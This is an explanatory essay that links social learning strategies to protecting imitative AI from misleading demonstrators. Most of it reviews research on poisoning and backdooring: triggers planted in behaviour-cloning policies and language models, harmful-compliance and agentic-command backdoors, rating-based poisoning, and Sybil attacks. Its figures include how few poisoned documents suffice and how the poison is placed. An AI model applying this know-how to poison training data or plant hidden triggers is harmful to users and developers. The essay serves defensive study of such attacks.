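# Social learning strategies and the protection of imitative AI from manipulative demonstrators

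## What are social learning strategies, and how can demonstrators mislead an imitative system?

A social learning strategy is a rule for deciding when to copy others, whom to copy and what to copy. Anthropologists and biologists developed the idea to explain how people and other animals benefit from what others know without copying too many of their mistakes. Many AI systems face a similar problem because they learn from what people do, write and approve of. Some of those people are careless or know how to do a different job from the one the system is learning, and a few may want the system to fail.

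Suppose a kitchen robot learns to put away crockery from ten people. Each person guides its arm to put away ten objects, which gives it a hundred demonstrations in total. About nine in ten of the objects are mugs and plates, which need a firm grip of, say, 20 newtons. The rest are wine glasses, which need about 5 newtons and break above 10. Nine of the people demonstrate the task as well as they can, and one wants the robot to break glasses. How far that person succeeds depends largely on how the robot combines the hundred demonstrations into one behaviour.

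A demonstrator here is any person or system whose behaviour, advice or feedback a learner may copy. An imitative system is an AI system trained, wholly or partly, to reproduce what demonstrators do or to infer goals from it.

### How AI systems learn from people

The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) to repeat the demonstrator's action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as the canonical approach to imitation learning. A cloned policy does not represent why people hold a wine glass gently, so it learns to reproduce the saboteur's grip like any other action.

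In inverse reinforcement learning, the system first infers the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue, then looks for the behaviour that maximises it. A robot that has inferred "keep the glass whole" may also handle a vase carefully without having been shown one, but a wrong inference will generalise just as widely.

Training a language model on human text is imitation on a much larger scale. The model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. Anyone whose writing ends up in that collection is a demonstrator, though most of them wrote without any thought of teaching a machine.

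People can also teach by rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they judge a system's outputs. Developers typically train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) connects this method with research on how norms develop in human societies through observation, rewards and sanctions. A rater who praises bad answers changes what the system does, even though raters never perform the task.

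All these methods have some way of settling disagreement between demonstrators, even if nobody chose it. Suppose each of the ten people shows the robot one wine glass, nine of them gripping it at 5 newtons and the saboteur at 25. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that training that penalises squared error favours the mean of conflicting demonstrations, while training that penalises absolute error favours the median. The mean here is 7 newtons, and the saboteur could push it past the breaking point by squeezing at more than 55. The median stays at 5 however hard the saboteur squeezes. Other policies learn the whole spread of demonstrated actions and sample from it, which lets them keep two good techniques separate instead of blending them into a bad one, but here such a policy would copy the saboteur and crush about one glass in ten.

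### Rules for copying

The usual classification of copying rules goes back to *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985), which applied methods from population biology to cultural change and modelled several ways in which copying can depart from chance. Boyd and Richerson called these departures biases, and "transmission bias" is still used as a synonym for "social learning strategy", the term the biologist Kevin Laland introduced in 2004. Laland argued that copying at random does little for the copier, so learners should be selective. In the review *Social Learning Strategies*, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018), including Laland, stress that the term makes no claim about mechanism. An animal can follow a strategy without knowing it, and the strategy may come from evolution, learning or culture. This makes the concept easy to apply to machines, since a policy that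 settles on the median grip is following a copying rule whether or not its designers intended one.

Some strategies govern when to copy. People and animals copy more when they are uncertain, and when finding out for themselves would be difficult or risky. Another such strategy is critical learning, which means copying first and learning for oneself if the result is unsatisfactory. Plain behaviour cloning has no such rule and copies every time.

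*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) uses the standard division of rules for choosing what or whom to copy into those based on the behaviour itself, on its frequency and on the demonstrator. In its example, a learner is choosing a tennis racket. A learner who prefers large rackets, whoever owns them, is using a rule based on the behaviour. One who wants the racket most players use is relying on frequency, and one who prefers the racket of a player from the same town is relying on the demonstrator.

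Conformist copying, the best-known frequency rule, means adopting the most common behaviour with a probability greater than its share among demonstrators. If seven people in ten hold a glass by the stem, a learner who copies one of the ten at random will do so 70% of the time, and a conformist will do so more often. Payoff-biased copying means adopting the behaviour that appears to have given the best result, such as the grip that left the most glasses intact. Nakata and colleagues instead use the term for copying the most successful person, which can include copying that person's irrelevant habits. Prestige-biased copying means copying demonstrators whom others admire, attend to or copy, as when a student picks a textbook by a Nobel laureate over one by a stranger.

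### Four kinds of misleading demonstrator

Each of these rules guards better against some bad demonstrators than against others, so it matters why a demonstration is bad. Suppose the tenth person in the kitchen grips a wine glass at 25 newtons.

A noisy demonstrator misleads an imitative system by accident. This person squeezes one glass too hard and lets the next one slip, and the errors have no consistent direction.

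An unrepresentative demonstrator acts well for a situation or aims that differ from the learner's. Such a demonstrator might have spent years in a canteen that uses steel goblets, where 25 newtons is the right grip. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

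A selective demonstrator shows only true results but chooses them to mislead. For example, a demonstrator who knows that the robot will mostly meet thin glasses might use only the few thick ones that survive a hard squeeze. A deceptive demonstrator shows or says something false to change what the learner does, for instance by swapping in a plastic replica that the robot records as glass. The term "manipulative" covers both kinds of demonstrator.

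The robot's camera may record much the same scene with the steel goblet, the thick glass and the plastic replica, since each is a stemmed vessel that withstands 25 newtons without breaking, but the remedies differ. More demonstrations from the same people will average out random errors, but they will only reinforce the canteen worker's habit. An inspector who checks whether each record is true will reject the replica but accept the thick glass, because nothing in that record is false.

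The number of demonstrators that a learner samples is n, and the misleading share, ε, is the fraction of demonstrators, or of demonstrations, that point to the wrong behaviour. With one saboteur among ten people, n = 10 and ε = 0.1. The two fractions can differ when one person gives more demonstrations than the others. Children and chimpanzees seem to attend to the number of people. Kendal and colleagues report that both prefer a behaviour that three individuals show once each to one that a single individual shows three times. Plain behaviour cloning counts demonstrations regardless of who gives them.

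### Why aimed errors do more harm than random ones

Random errors tend to cancel. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why for tasks with two possible answers, such as "grip firmly" and "grip gently". If random errors flip each answer with probability ε, a candidate rule that is truly wrong in a fraction r of cases will disagree with a fraction ε + r(1 − 2ε) of the demonstrations. This fraction rises with r as long as ε is below one half, so given enough demonstrations, the most accurate rule also fits the noisy data best.

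In the kitchen, the correct rule is "gentle for wine glasses, firm for everything else". A simpler rule, "firm for everything", is wrong for the one object in ten that is a wine glass. With 10% random errors, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the demonstrations and the simpler rule with 18%. With 40% random errors, the figures are 40% and 42%, so the correct rule still fits better, but by two percentage points instead of eight. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so it is sixteen times as large at 40% errors as at 10%.

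A saboteur can do more damage by choosing which objects to demonstrate. The nine honest people supply ninety demonstrations, about nine of which show a gentle grip on a wine glass. The saboteur uses all ten of his demonstrations to show a firm grip on a wine glass. The correct rule then conflicts with ten demonstrations and the lazy rule with only about nine, so a robot that picks the best-fitting rule will break wine glasses. Ten random errors, scattered over all hundred objects, would have spoiled about one wine-glass demonstration.

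More data of the same kind would not help the robot. Diochnos presents a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li showing that a learner can be sure of keeping its error below a level a only if the share of maliciously chosen examples is less than a/(1 + a). For an error limit of 10%, that is one example in eleven. At exactly that share, the false wine-glass demonstrations match the honest ones in number, and no algorithm can tell which set is true. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), the best error that a learner can guarantee with a single fixed rule is about ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the share of malicious examples. That is 11% when one example in ten is malicious, and a learner that randomises its answers can get down to about half of that. These worst cases require a type of situation so rare that the attacker can supply at least as many examples of it as the honest demonstrators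 do, though most real tasks probably include some.

Much of the saboteur's power comes from choosing where to place the false examples. Diochnos also considers a weaker adversary, who can falsify only the answers to randomly selected examples. A learner with enough data and a known upper limit on the corrupted share can cope with this adversary as long as the share is below one half. In the kitchen, this would mean handing out the objects at random. The saboteur would then get about one wine glass, like everybody else, and could give one false demonstration with it against nine true ones. A rating scheme that assigns items to raters at random has some of this protection, which is absent when a system learns from whatever people choose to publish.

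An attacker who can alter other people's records is stronger still, because each change removes a true example as well as adding a false one. If ten of a hundred honest demonstrations involved wine glasses, changing six of those ten would reverse the majority among them. Diochnos gives a formal example in which an attacker defeats standard learning by changing a share of the labels only slightly above half the permitted error. Computer scientists call such attacks poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what a system learns.

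A saboteur can also adapt to the system's defences. Suppose the designers discard every wine-glass demonstration above 15 newtons. The filter removes the worst accidents, because a clumsy person does not know the threshold. A saboteur who does know it will grip at 12 newtons, which passes the filter and still breaks the glass. The formal models of malicious noise allow for this kind of opponent by letting each false example depend on all the examples before it.

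### Evolutionary success and engineering safety

Research on social learning strategies mostly uses evolutionary models to study which rule gains fitness in a population, whereas an engineer wants to know which rule keeps one particular system safe.

Copying can spread through a population without raising its average fitness, as a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows. *Cognitive culture* (Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) describes the model as a starting point for the field. In a changing environment, some individuals put effort into finding out for themselves what works, and others copy. Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have first-hand knowledge. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information goes out of date. The population settles where both types do equally well, and its average fitness is no higher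 than if nobody had copied.

Rendell and colleagues report something similar from a computer tournament. Entrants submitted strategies for agents in a simulated world with a hundred possible behaviours and shifting payoffs. In each round, an agent could discover a behaviour at random, observe others, or perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. The winning strategy learned almost exclusively by observing. Yet the successful strategies did worse when every agent used the same strategy than when other strategies supplied information. A developer who installs the same copying rule in every robot is closer to the single-strategy case, at least where the robots also learn from one another.

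Copying worked well in the tournament because agents generally performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out worse options for observers. A saboteur removes this benefit by performing whatever will harm the observer most.

Natural selection can also favour rules whose failures an engineer could not accept. Kendal and colleagues describe social learning strategies as imperfect heuristics, which produce reasonably good behaviour with little effort but also some harmful behaviour. Such a rule can spread through a population even if it ruins some of those who follow it, provided that the others gain enough. The same average result might be unacceptable in a robot that handles medicines instead of wine glasses.

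The bad information in these models usually arises without any intent to deceive. In Rogers's model it is out of date, and in the tournament it results from errors in observation or from payoffs that have since changed. A strategy's success under these conditions is evidence that it copes with error, but showing that it also copes with deceit takes a further argument or an experiment with demonstrators who lie.

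## How much harm can a few false demonstrations do?

Engineers have run experiments of this kind on machine learners. They mix a known share of false demonstrations into the training data, train the system as usual, without any defence, and measure how much worse it behaves. Most of the false demonstrations come from simulated saboteurs, so the results apply directly to deceit, not only to error.

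### Malicious and random errors in two grid worlds

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) compared deliberate errors with random ones. The method tested, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, describes behaviour by its features, such as how often a demonstrator visits a dangerous place. It infers a reward that leads the learner to match the demonstrations' average features while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible.

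Alipanah used two simulated grids in which an agent moves towards a goal. In the first, CliffWorld, a cliff lies between the start and the goal. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 at the cliff, and loses 1 for every step. Each episode lasts ten steps, and the agent can receive the reward or the penalty on several of those steps.

Each training set held 1,000 demonstrations, some from a competent expert and the rest from either a malicious or a random demonstrator. The malicious demonstrator sought the lowest score possible under a limit on how far its average features could differ from the expert's, and the random demonstrator had the same limit. Alipanah then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it by the true reward.

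With expert data alone, the policy scored about 16 points. Under the loosest limit, 10% malicious data lowered the score to about 6, and purely malicious data lowered it to about −80. Random data had to reach roughly 50% to do as much damage as 10% malicious data.

A short calculation accounts for these figures. The learner matches the average features of its data, and the true score is a weighted sum of those features, so the learner's expected score is a weighted average too:

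V(learner) = (1 − ε) × V(expert) + ε × V(false demonstrator)

Here V is the expected score and ε is the share of demonstrations that are misleading. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−80), or 6.4. The damage therefore grows in proportion to ε. It is disproportionate only compared with random error, because each malicious demonstration did about five times as much harm as a random one.

The loosest limit, however, allowed demonstrations that anyone watching would notice, since a demonstrator has to spend about seven of ten steps on the cliff to score −80. Under the tightest limit that Alipanah plotted, even purely malicious data only halved the learner's score, to about 8. By the same formula, 10% of such data would lower it by less than one point. Close resemblance to the expert therefore gave real protection against a small minority of malicious demonstrations, but not against a large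 one.

The malicious demonstrator's errors clustered around the cliff edge, where a small departure from expert behaviour lowers the score most, although its instructions did not single out those squares. The second grid, Four Rooms, has fewer such places. It is larger, its episodes last fifty steps, and its one hazardous square deducts only 3 points. With the limit set to the same number as CliffWorld's loosest, purely malicious data lowered the score from about zero to about −25. Malicious data was still worse than random data in Four Rooms, but by a smaller margin than in CliffWorld.

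Koev (2024), in *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found more tolerance of malicious demonstrations. Koev tested an algorithm in which a neural network learns to tell demonstrations from the learner's own attempts, and the learner is rewarded when the network mistakes its attempts for demonstrations. The tasks were two versions of landing a spacecraft and a game of collecting treasure among dragons. The malicious demonstrators pursued the reverse of the true reward. In the treasure game, for example, they walked up to a dragon and stayed there until it killed them. When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the learner did about as well as with none. When 25% or 50% were, it failed to learn any of the three tasks.

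Koev also mixed competent demonstrators who had different aims. A spacecraft trained on equal numbers of approaches from the left and the right scored 274, compared with 264 for the control. In the treasure game, a learner that had watched some demonstrators fetch gold and others fetch a gem never learned to fetch both.

Koev trained each system only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The two theses also used different algorithms, tasks and saboteurs, so it is impossible to tell which of these made 10% harmful in one and harmless in the other. Neither result supports treating 10% as a generally safe share.

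### Hidden responses to a trigger

The saboteurs in both theses made the learner worse at its job, and a developer would probably notice that in testing. A more careful saboteur leaves ordinary performance intact and plants a hidden response to a particular signal. Computer scientists call the hidden response a backdoor and the signal a trigger.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted a backdoor in a simulated racing car. The car learned by behaviour cloning from images of the track, each paired with one of five actions. The researchers added a small red square to the corner of some of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated. They did not change the actions, so every recorded action still suited the road in the picture.

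Altering 2.31% of the dataset was enough to make the car accelerate 96% of the time when the square appeared, compared with 31% for a car trained on unaltered data. Without the square, it drove almost as well as the other car, scoring 839 points against 841, so it would have passed an ordinary driving test.

The damage on the road depended on timing. In one test, the researchers showed the square at a hundred random moments in a drive, and the average score fell only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight is often harmless. They then showed it a hundred times at moments when the car was almost certain that another action was right, such as turning in a sharp bend. The average score fell to about −4,700, though it varied widely between drives.

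A saboteur in the kitchen could do something similar using only correct grips. Suppose he demonstrates only with mugs, putting a red sticker on each one before holding it firmly, as he should. An inspector who checked each grip would find no errors, but the robot may learn that a red sticker calls for a firm grip and later crush a wine glass that has one.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

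The same technique works on language models, where the false demonstrations can be a far smaller share of the data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from web pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to find out how many false documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most of the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each false document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

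The attack worked on models of every size with 250 false documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about one part in 600,000. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, a share more than twenty times as large, but the attack had much the same effect on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many false ones the attack needed. But when all the false examples came first, training on many clean ones afterwards removed most of the effect.

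Random corruption, by contrast, does less damage when it is diluted with clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without any particular target and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

Dilution probably fails against a backdoor because the clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. In the kitchen, the saboteur needed ten false wine-glass demonstrations to outnumber nine honest ones. If he had brought a kind of vessel that nobody else used, no honest demonstration would have contradicted even a single false one. Similarly, when an attacker invents a trigger, every example containing it is misleading, however few such examples there are in the whole collection. The attacker then needs only enough false examples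 for the model to learn the association.

Getting 250 documents into a training collection is harder than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that each attempt to post a comment under a web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting that comment into the final training data. At that rate, 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

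### Replications and counter-evidence

Later studies support the finding that the number of false examples matters more than their share, but they differ on how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. That threshold held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 false examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

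The most serious challenge to the figure of 250 is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues wanted the trigger to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, which is a more demanding behaviour than writing gibberish. They also put each model through clean post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues had left both matters open. In this setting, 250 documents had no effect on any model Hu and colleagues tried.

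A much larger attack, by Hu and colleagues, did survive. They made 0.1% of the pretraining text false, or about half a million documents. The resulting agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command in about half of all single attempts. Given 32 attempts at each request, it ran the command at least once on 93% of the test requests. That share was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion, so the larger models were more vulnerable.

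These results came from documents that stated a rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software change. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation between a user and an assistant. With the same trigger and share of the data, the largest model's figure was 3%, compared with 93% for the stated rule. They suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a belief about the world in place. If so, a developer who screens only demonstrations of behaviour will miss the more effective attack.

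### Misleading by approval

People who only rate a model's answers can mislead it too. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and give answers a thumbs up or down. The user asked the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then approved the false one whenever it appeared. One of the false statements described an invented animal called a wag.

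Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the malicious user. The model chose the false claim about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the user's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?" In a similar test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false news from 34% to 73%.

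The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At first the false claim about wags did not appear in these answers at all, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it appeared in only 16% of them. Insecure programming habits spread far more easily. With just 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's answers to coding questions contained the security flaw that the user had approved. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to overturn what it knows. The training method also mattered. With a common alternative, the rates for the false claim about wags were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers.

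The malicious user put the false statement into the prompt, then approved the model's answer when it repeated the falsehood. That approval taught the model to prefer the false answer by marking it as good, which a prompt alone does not do.

### When honest data helps the saboteur

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthened the effect of false data. They instructed a model always to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

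The lists evidently carry faint statistical traces of the instruction, which a copy of the same model can pick up. Clarke and colleagues explain the effect of the clean lists with a simple regression model. When every training example involves both Michael and a list of numbers, German could be linked to either, and the usual preference for simple solutions favours the task over the name. The clean lists rule out a link between German and the task alone, so the learner attaches German to the name.

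The same thing happened with harmful behaviour and without any hidden traces. Clarke and colleagues used examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, each under a prompt that asked for this. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time under that prompt, no more than before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 16%. *SilentCall* fits this account, since clean data there kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as false ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the bad behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

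Even with clean data added, Clarke and colleagues needed a minimum number of false examples for an attack to work. But a developer who tests a doubtful batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

### From toy tasks to large systems

The percentages from the grid worlds do not carry over to large systems. Alipanah's formula holds because the learner matches average features and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A large neural network does not necessarily average its demonstrations, and the backdoor experiments show that it can keep a false behaviour separate from what it learns from honest demonstrations. Alipanah's saboteur also had complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour and the environment, which real attackers rarely have. The racing experiment used only one game and a simulated expert.

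There is stronger evidence that deliberate errors do more harm than random ones, because the learning theory predicts it and the grid-world experiments confirm it. The evidence that it matters where the errors fall is even stronger. This effect appears at the edge of a cliff, in a sharp bend and in documents with a rare trigger, in systems that otherwise have little in common.

The language-model experiments are closer to practice, but they also have gaps. Souly and colleagues tested the largest models, but only on simple behaviours and without realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues included post-training, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters. In their experiments, larger models were more vulnerable, which gives no reason to expect that even larger systems are safer. It is unknown whether this trend continues in commercial models, which are far larger.

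A developer therefore cannot make a system safe just by capping untrusted data at some percentage of the total. A 1% cap is nearly 300 times the share that 250 false documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' smallest model, and about 6,000 times the share for their largest. The developer would learn more by counting, for each kind of situation, how many demonstrations come from unchecked people and how many independent demonstrations could counter them. Triggers make this difficult because the developer does not know in advance which situations to count.

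## When does copying the majority protect a learner?

Conformist copying is the most direct way to use honest demonstrations to counter false ones. If nine of the ten people in a kitchen hold a wine glass gently and the tenth is a saboteur, a robot that does what most people do will ignore the saboteur. This works only if most of the demonstrators the robot counts are right, and a saboteur can change who gets counted in several ways.

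### How a conformist chooses

A common formula for conformist copying appears in *Model 19*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution:

P(adopt behaviour i) = n_i^f / Σ_j n_j^f

Here n_i is the number of sampled demonstrators who show behaviour i, and the sum runs over all observed behaviours. The exponent f sets the strength of conformity. When f = 1, the learner copies each behaviour in proportion to its share, as if picking a demonstrator at random. Larger values favour the most common behaviour, and when f is very large the learner almost always follows the majority.

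Suppose two people grip a glass gently and one grips it firmly. With f = 1, the learner adopts the gentle grip with probability 2/3. With f = 3, the probability rises to 2³/(2³ + 1³), or 8/9. If nine people grip the glass gently and one saboteur grips it firmly, a conformist with f = 3 copies the saboteur once in 730 times, compared with once in ten for a learner with f = 1. Conformity this strong is realistic, since the human average was f = 3.3 in an experiment by Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), which *Model 19* cites.

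The formula does not depend on whether a behaviour is right. If two of the three people are saboteurs, the same learner copies them with probability 8/9.

### Why conformity might evolve

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, asked when natural selection would favour copying the majority. They assume that people also learn for themselves and are right more often than chance. If people who behave wrongly are also less likely to survive, the better behaviour becomes the more common one in each place. A newcomer is then more likely to get it right by copying the most common behaviour than by copying a random resident, who may be mistaken or may also have just arrived.

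Boyd and Richerson showed that copying the majority can benefit a learner in environments that differ from place to place. John Tooby objected that the strategy would fail in environments that change over time. Just after a change, the most common behaviour is outdated, so strong conformity would preserve that behaviour and keep a better one from spreading.

To test this objection, Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of groups living in one of two environments, each with its own best behaviour. In every generation, individuals copied others, learned for themselves and sometimes moved to another group, and those with the wrong behaviour were less likely to survive. The environment could switch at any time. Individuals inherited their reliance on copying and the strength of their conformity, so both could evolve.

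Conformity evolved almost to its maximum when the environment had a 2% to 20% chance of switching each generation, and it stayed above 80% of the maximum until that chance reached about 40%. Heavy reliance on copying required a much more stable environment. Even where individuals mostly learned for themselves, they benefited from following the majority when they did copy. Conformity weakened when individual learning was barely better than guessing, because the majority was then hardly more reliable than a random person.

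The majority is informative in this model because individual learning and survival keep moving each group towards the right behaviour. The model includes no deception. Saboteurs would move a group away from that behaviour, so the argument extends to deceit only where honest learning outweighs their influence.

The model also leaves out an important rival strategy. *Model 19* adds learners who can recognise the better behaviour if any of the people they sample shows it. In a changing environment, these learners beat conformists unless recognising the better behaviour takes a lot of effort. Conformists do better when conditions differ between places, if they sample enough people, conform strongly and need slightly less effort to get their information. Deffner and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who conformed more after moving to a new group than after a change that affected everyone.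 A robot would therefore benefit more from copying the majority when it arrives in a kitchen with settled habits than just after the kitchen has bought new glasses.

### The chance of a wrong majority

The benefit of a majority is easy to calculate if demonstrators err independently. With five demonstrators, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong, which has the probability

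10ε³(1 − ε)² + 5ε⁴(1 − ε) + ε⁵

At ε = 0.1, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.009. A learner who copies one random person is wrong more than ten times as often. The same calculation for other numbers of demonstrators gives these chances of a wrong majority:

| Demonstrators | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
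| 25 | under 0.000001 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 101 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If each demonstrator independently has a less than one-half chance of misleading the learner, adding demonstrators makes the majority more likely to be right. If the chance is greater than one half, adding demonstrators makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and at exactly one half, the number of demonstrators makes no difference.

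These figures are for a learner that always follows the majority. A learner with f = 3 sometimes follows the minority, so with five demonstrators and ε = 0.1, its chance of error is about 0.03 instead of 0.009. Always following the majority therefore reduces the chance of error when most demonstrators are right but increases it when most are wrong.

Copying the majority protects a learner from liars as well as it does from people who make honest mistakes and are wrong just as often. This holds as long as the learner samples demonstrators at random from a large crowd and each one errs independently, but saboteurs have good reason to break both conditions.

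### Shared errors

Demonstrators who learned from the same teacher, or read the same website, tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two demonstrators have correlation ρ, then n of them carry about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 25 demonstrators and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent demonstrators is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. Adding more demonstrators hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can't exceed five.

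The formula gives the uncertainty of an average, and a majority vote can be less reliable than the formula implies. Suppose each of 25 people has a 45% chance of repeating the advice of one popular website and otherwise judges alone. The website and the individual judgements are each wrong 10% of the time. The correlation between any two people's errors is about 0.2, and the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with less than once in a million for 25 independent people. Nearly all of the majority's errors happen when the website is wrong. A saboteur who took over the website could mislead the majority about half the time without contacting any of the 25 people.

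Demonstrators that are copies of one language model share errors, and letting them confer may make matters worse. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences. These effects changed nonlinearly with group size, so a developer cannot treat each added agent as another independent vote.

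### False majorities

A saboteur can also gain a majority where there are few honest demonstrations, as with the ten false wine-glass demonstrations against nine honest ones. Conformity with f = 3 then raises the learner's chance of copying the false grip from 53% to 58%.

The robot can do better by counting people instead of demonstrations. If each person gets one vote on how to hold a wine glass, the saboteur has one vote against as many as nine. This does not help with a backdoor trigger, because only the saboteur has shown the robot what to do when the trigger is present. A learner could refuse to act until enough independent people have shown it what to do in a situation, but it would first have to recognise that the trigger makes the situation new.

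Counting people also gives the saboteur a reason to pretend to be several people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose the demonstrations arrive over the internet and he opens 20 accounts, while the nine honest people have one each. A learner that copies a random account follows him 69% of the time, and a conformist with f = 3 does so 92% of the time. Majority copying therefore needs a way to limit each person to one vote, such as checking identities or making accounts expensive.

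### Committed minorities

When learners copy one another, a minority can spread its behaviour through the whole group without fake accounts. Suppose a quarter of a large group always shows the wrong behaviour. In each round, everyone else looks at what three random members did in the previous round and applies the conformity formula with f = 3. By chance, some of them see two or three committed members and switch, so more people show the wrong behaviour in the next round. Its share rises from 25% to 39% after one round and 52% after two, and it eventually takes over.

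If a tenth of the group is committed, that minority also wins, but it takes sixteen rounds to grow past half the group. Without conformity it would take six, so conformity delays the takeover instead of preventing it. Larger samples protect better. If everyone looks at nine members and always follows the majority, a committed tenth makes almost no progress, though a committed quarter still wins.

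Language models can behave in a similar way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a game in which agents repeatedly try to agree on a name. After all 24 agents had settled on one name, six of them began using another and never switched back. Each failed match gave an uncommitted agent a chance to switch, and after 162 interactions the new name had completely replaced the old one. This was a single run of one model, so it illustrates the process but doesn't show how often it happens.

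A robot that learns once from a fixed set of recordings is safe from this process because the saboteur's share of the recordings cannot grow, but that share can grow when systems train on one another's output.

### How people respond to majorities

In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments with 99, 57, 38 and 61 participants, nearly all of them students. Each task had two possible answers. In the second experiment, participants looked at two shapes for four seconds and judged whether they were the same shape seen from different angles. They then saw the answers of 4 to 12 demonstrators, split in ratios from 7:5 to 4:0, and could change their minds.

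In experiments by Morgan and colleagues, people copied more when the demonstrators agreed more strongly and, in three of the four experiments, when there were more demonstrators. People also copied more when they were less confident in their own answers, which helped them because unconfident participants were wrong more often. Morgan and colleagues also proved that stronger agreement makes a majority more likely to be right if the demonstrators judge independently and do better than chance.

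Strict conformity, in which people switch disproportionately often to the majority's answer, was rarer. It appeared only when there were many demonstrators and people had little confidence in their own judgement, and even then a bare majority was not enough. This caution would partly protect a learner against a narrow false majority, but the learner would also miss some good advice.

In the first two experiments, the researchers invented most of the demonstrators' answers. They told participants that some answers were genuine and that only the trials with genuine answers affected their pay, but didn't say which trials those were. Participants therefore had a reason to take every answer seriously, and nothing led them to suspect that a demonstrator wanted them to fail.

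In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) tested whether the number of options matters. They recruited 101 people and analysed the 74 who passed two attention checks. In groups of 5 to 11, participants looked at between two and six lines for three seconds and chose the longest. They then saw one another's real choices and chose again for money.

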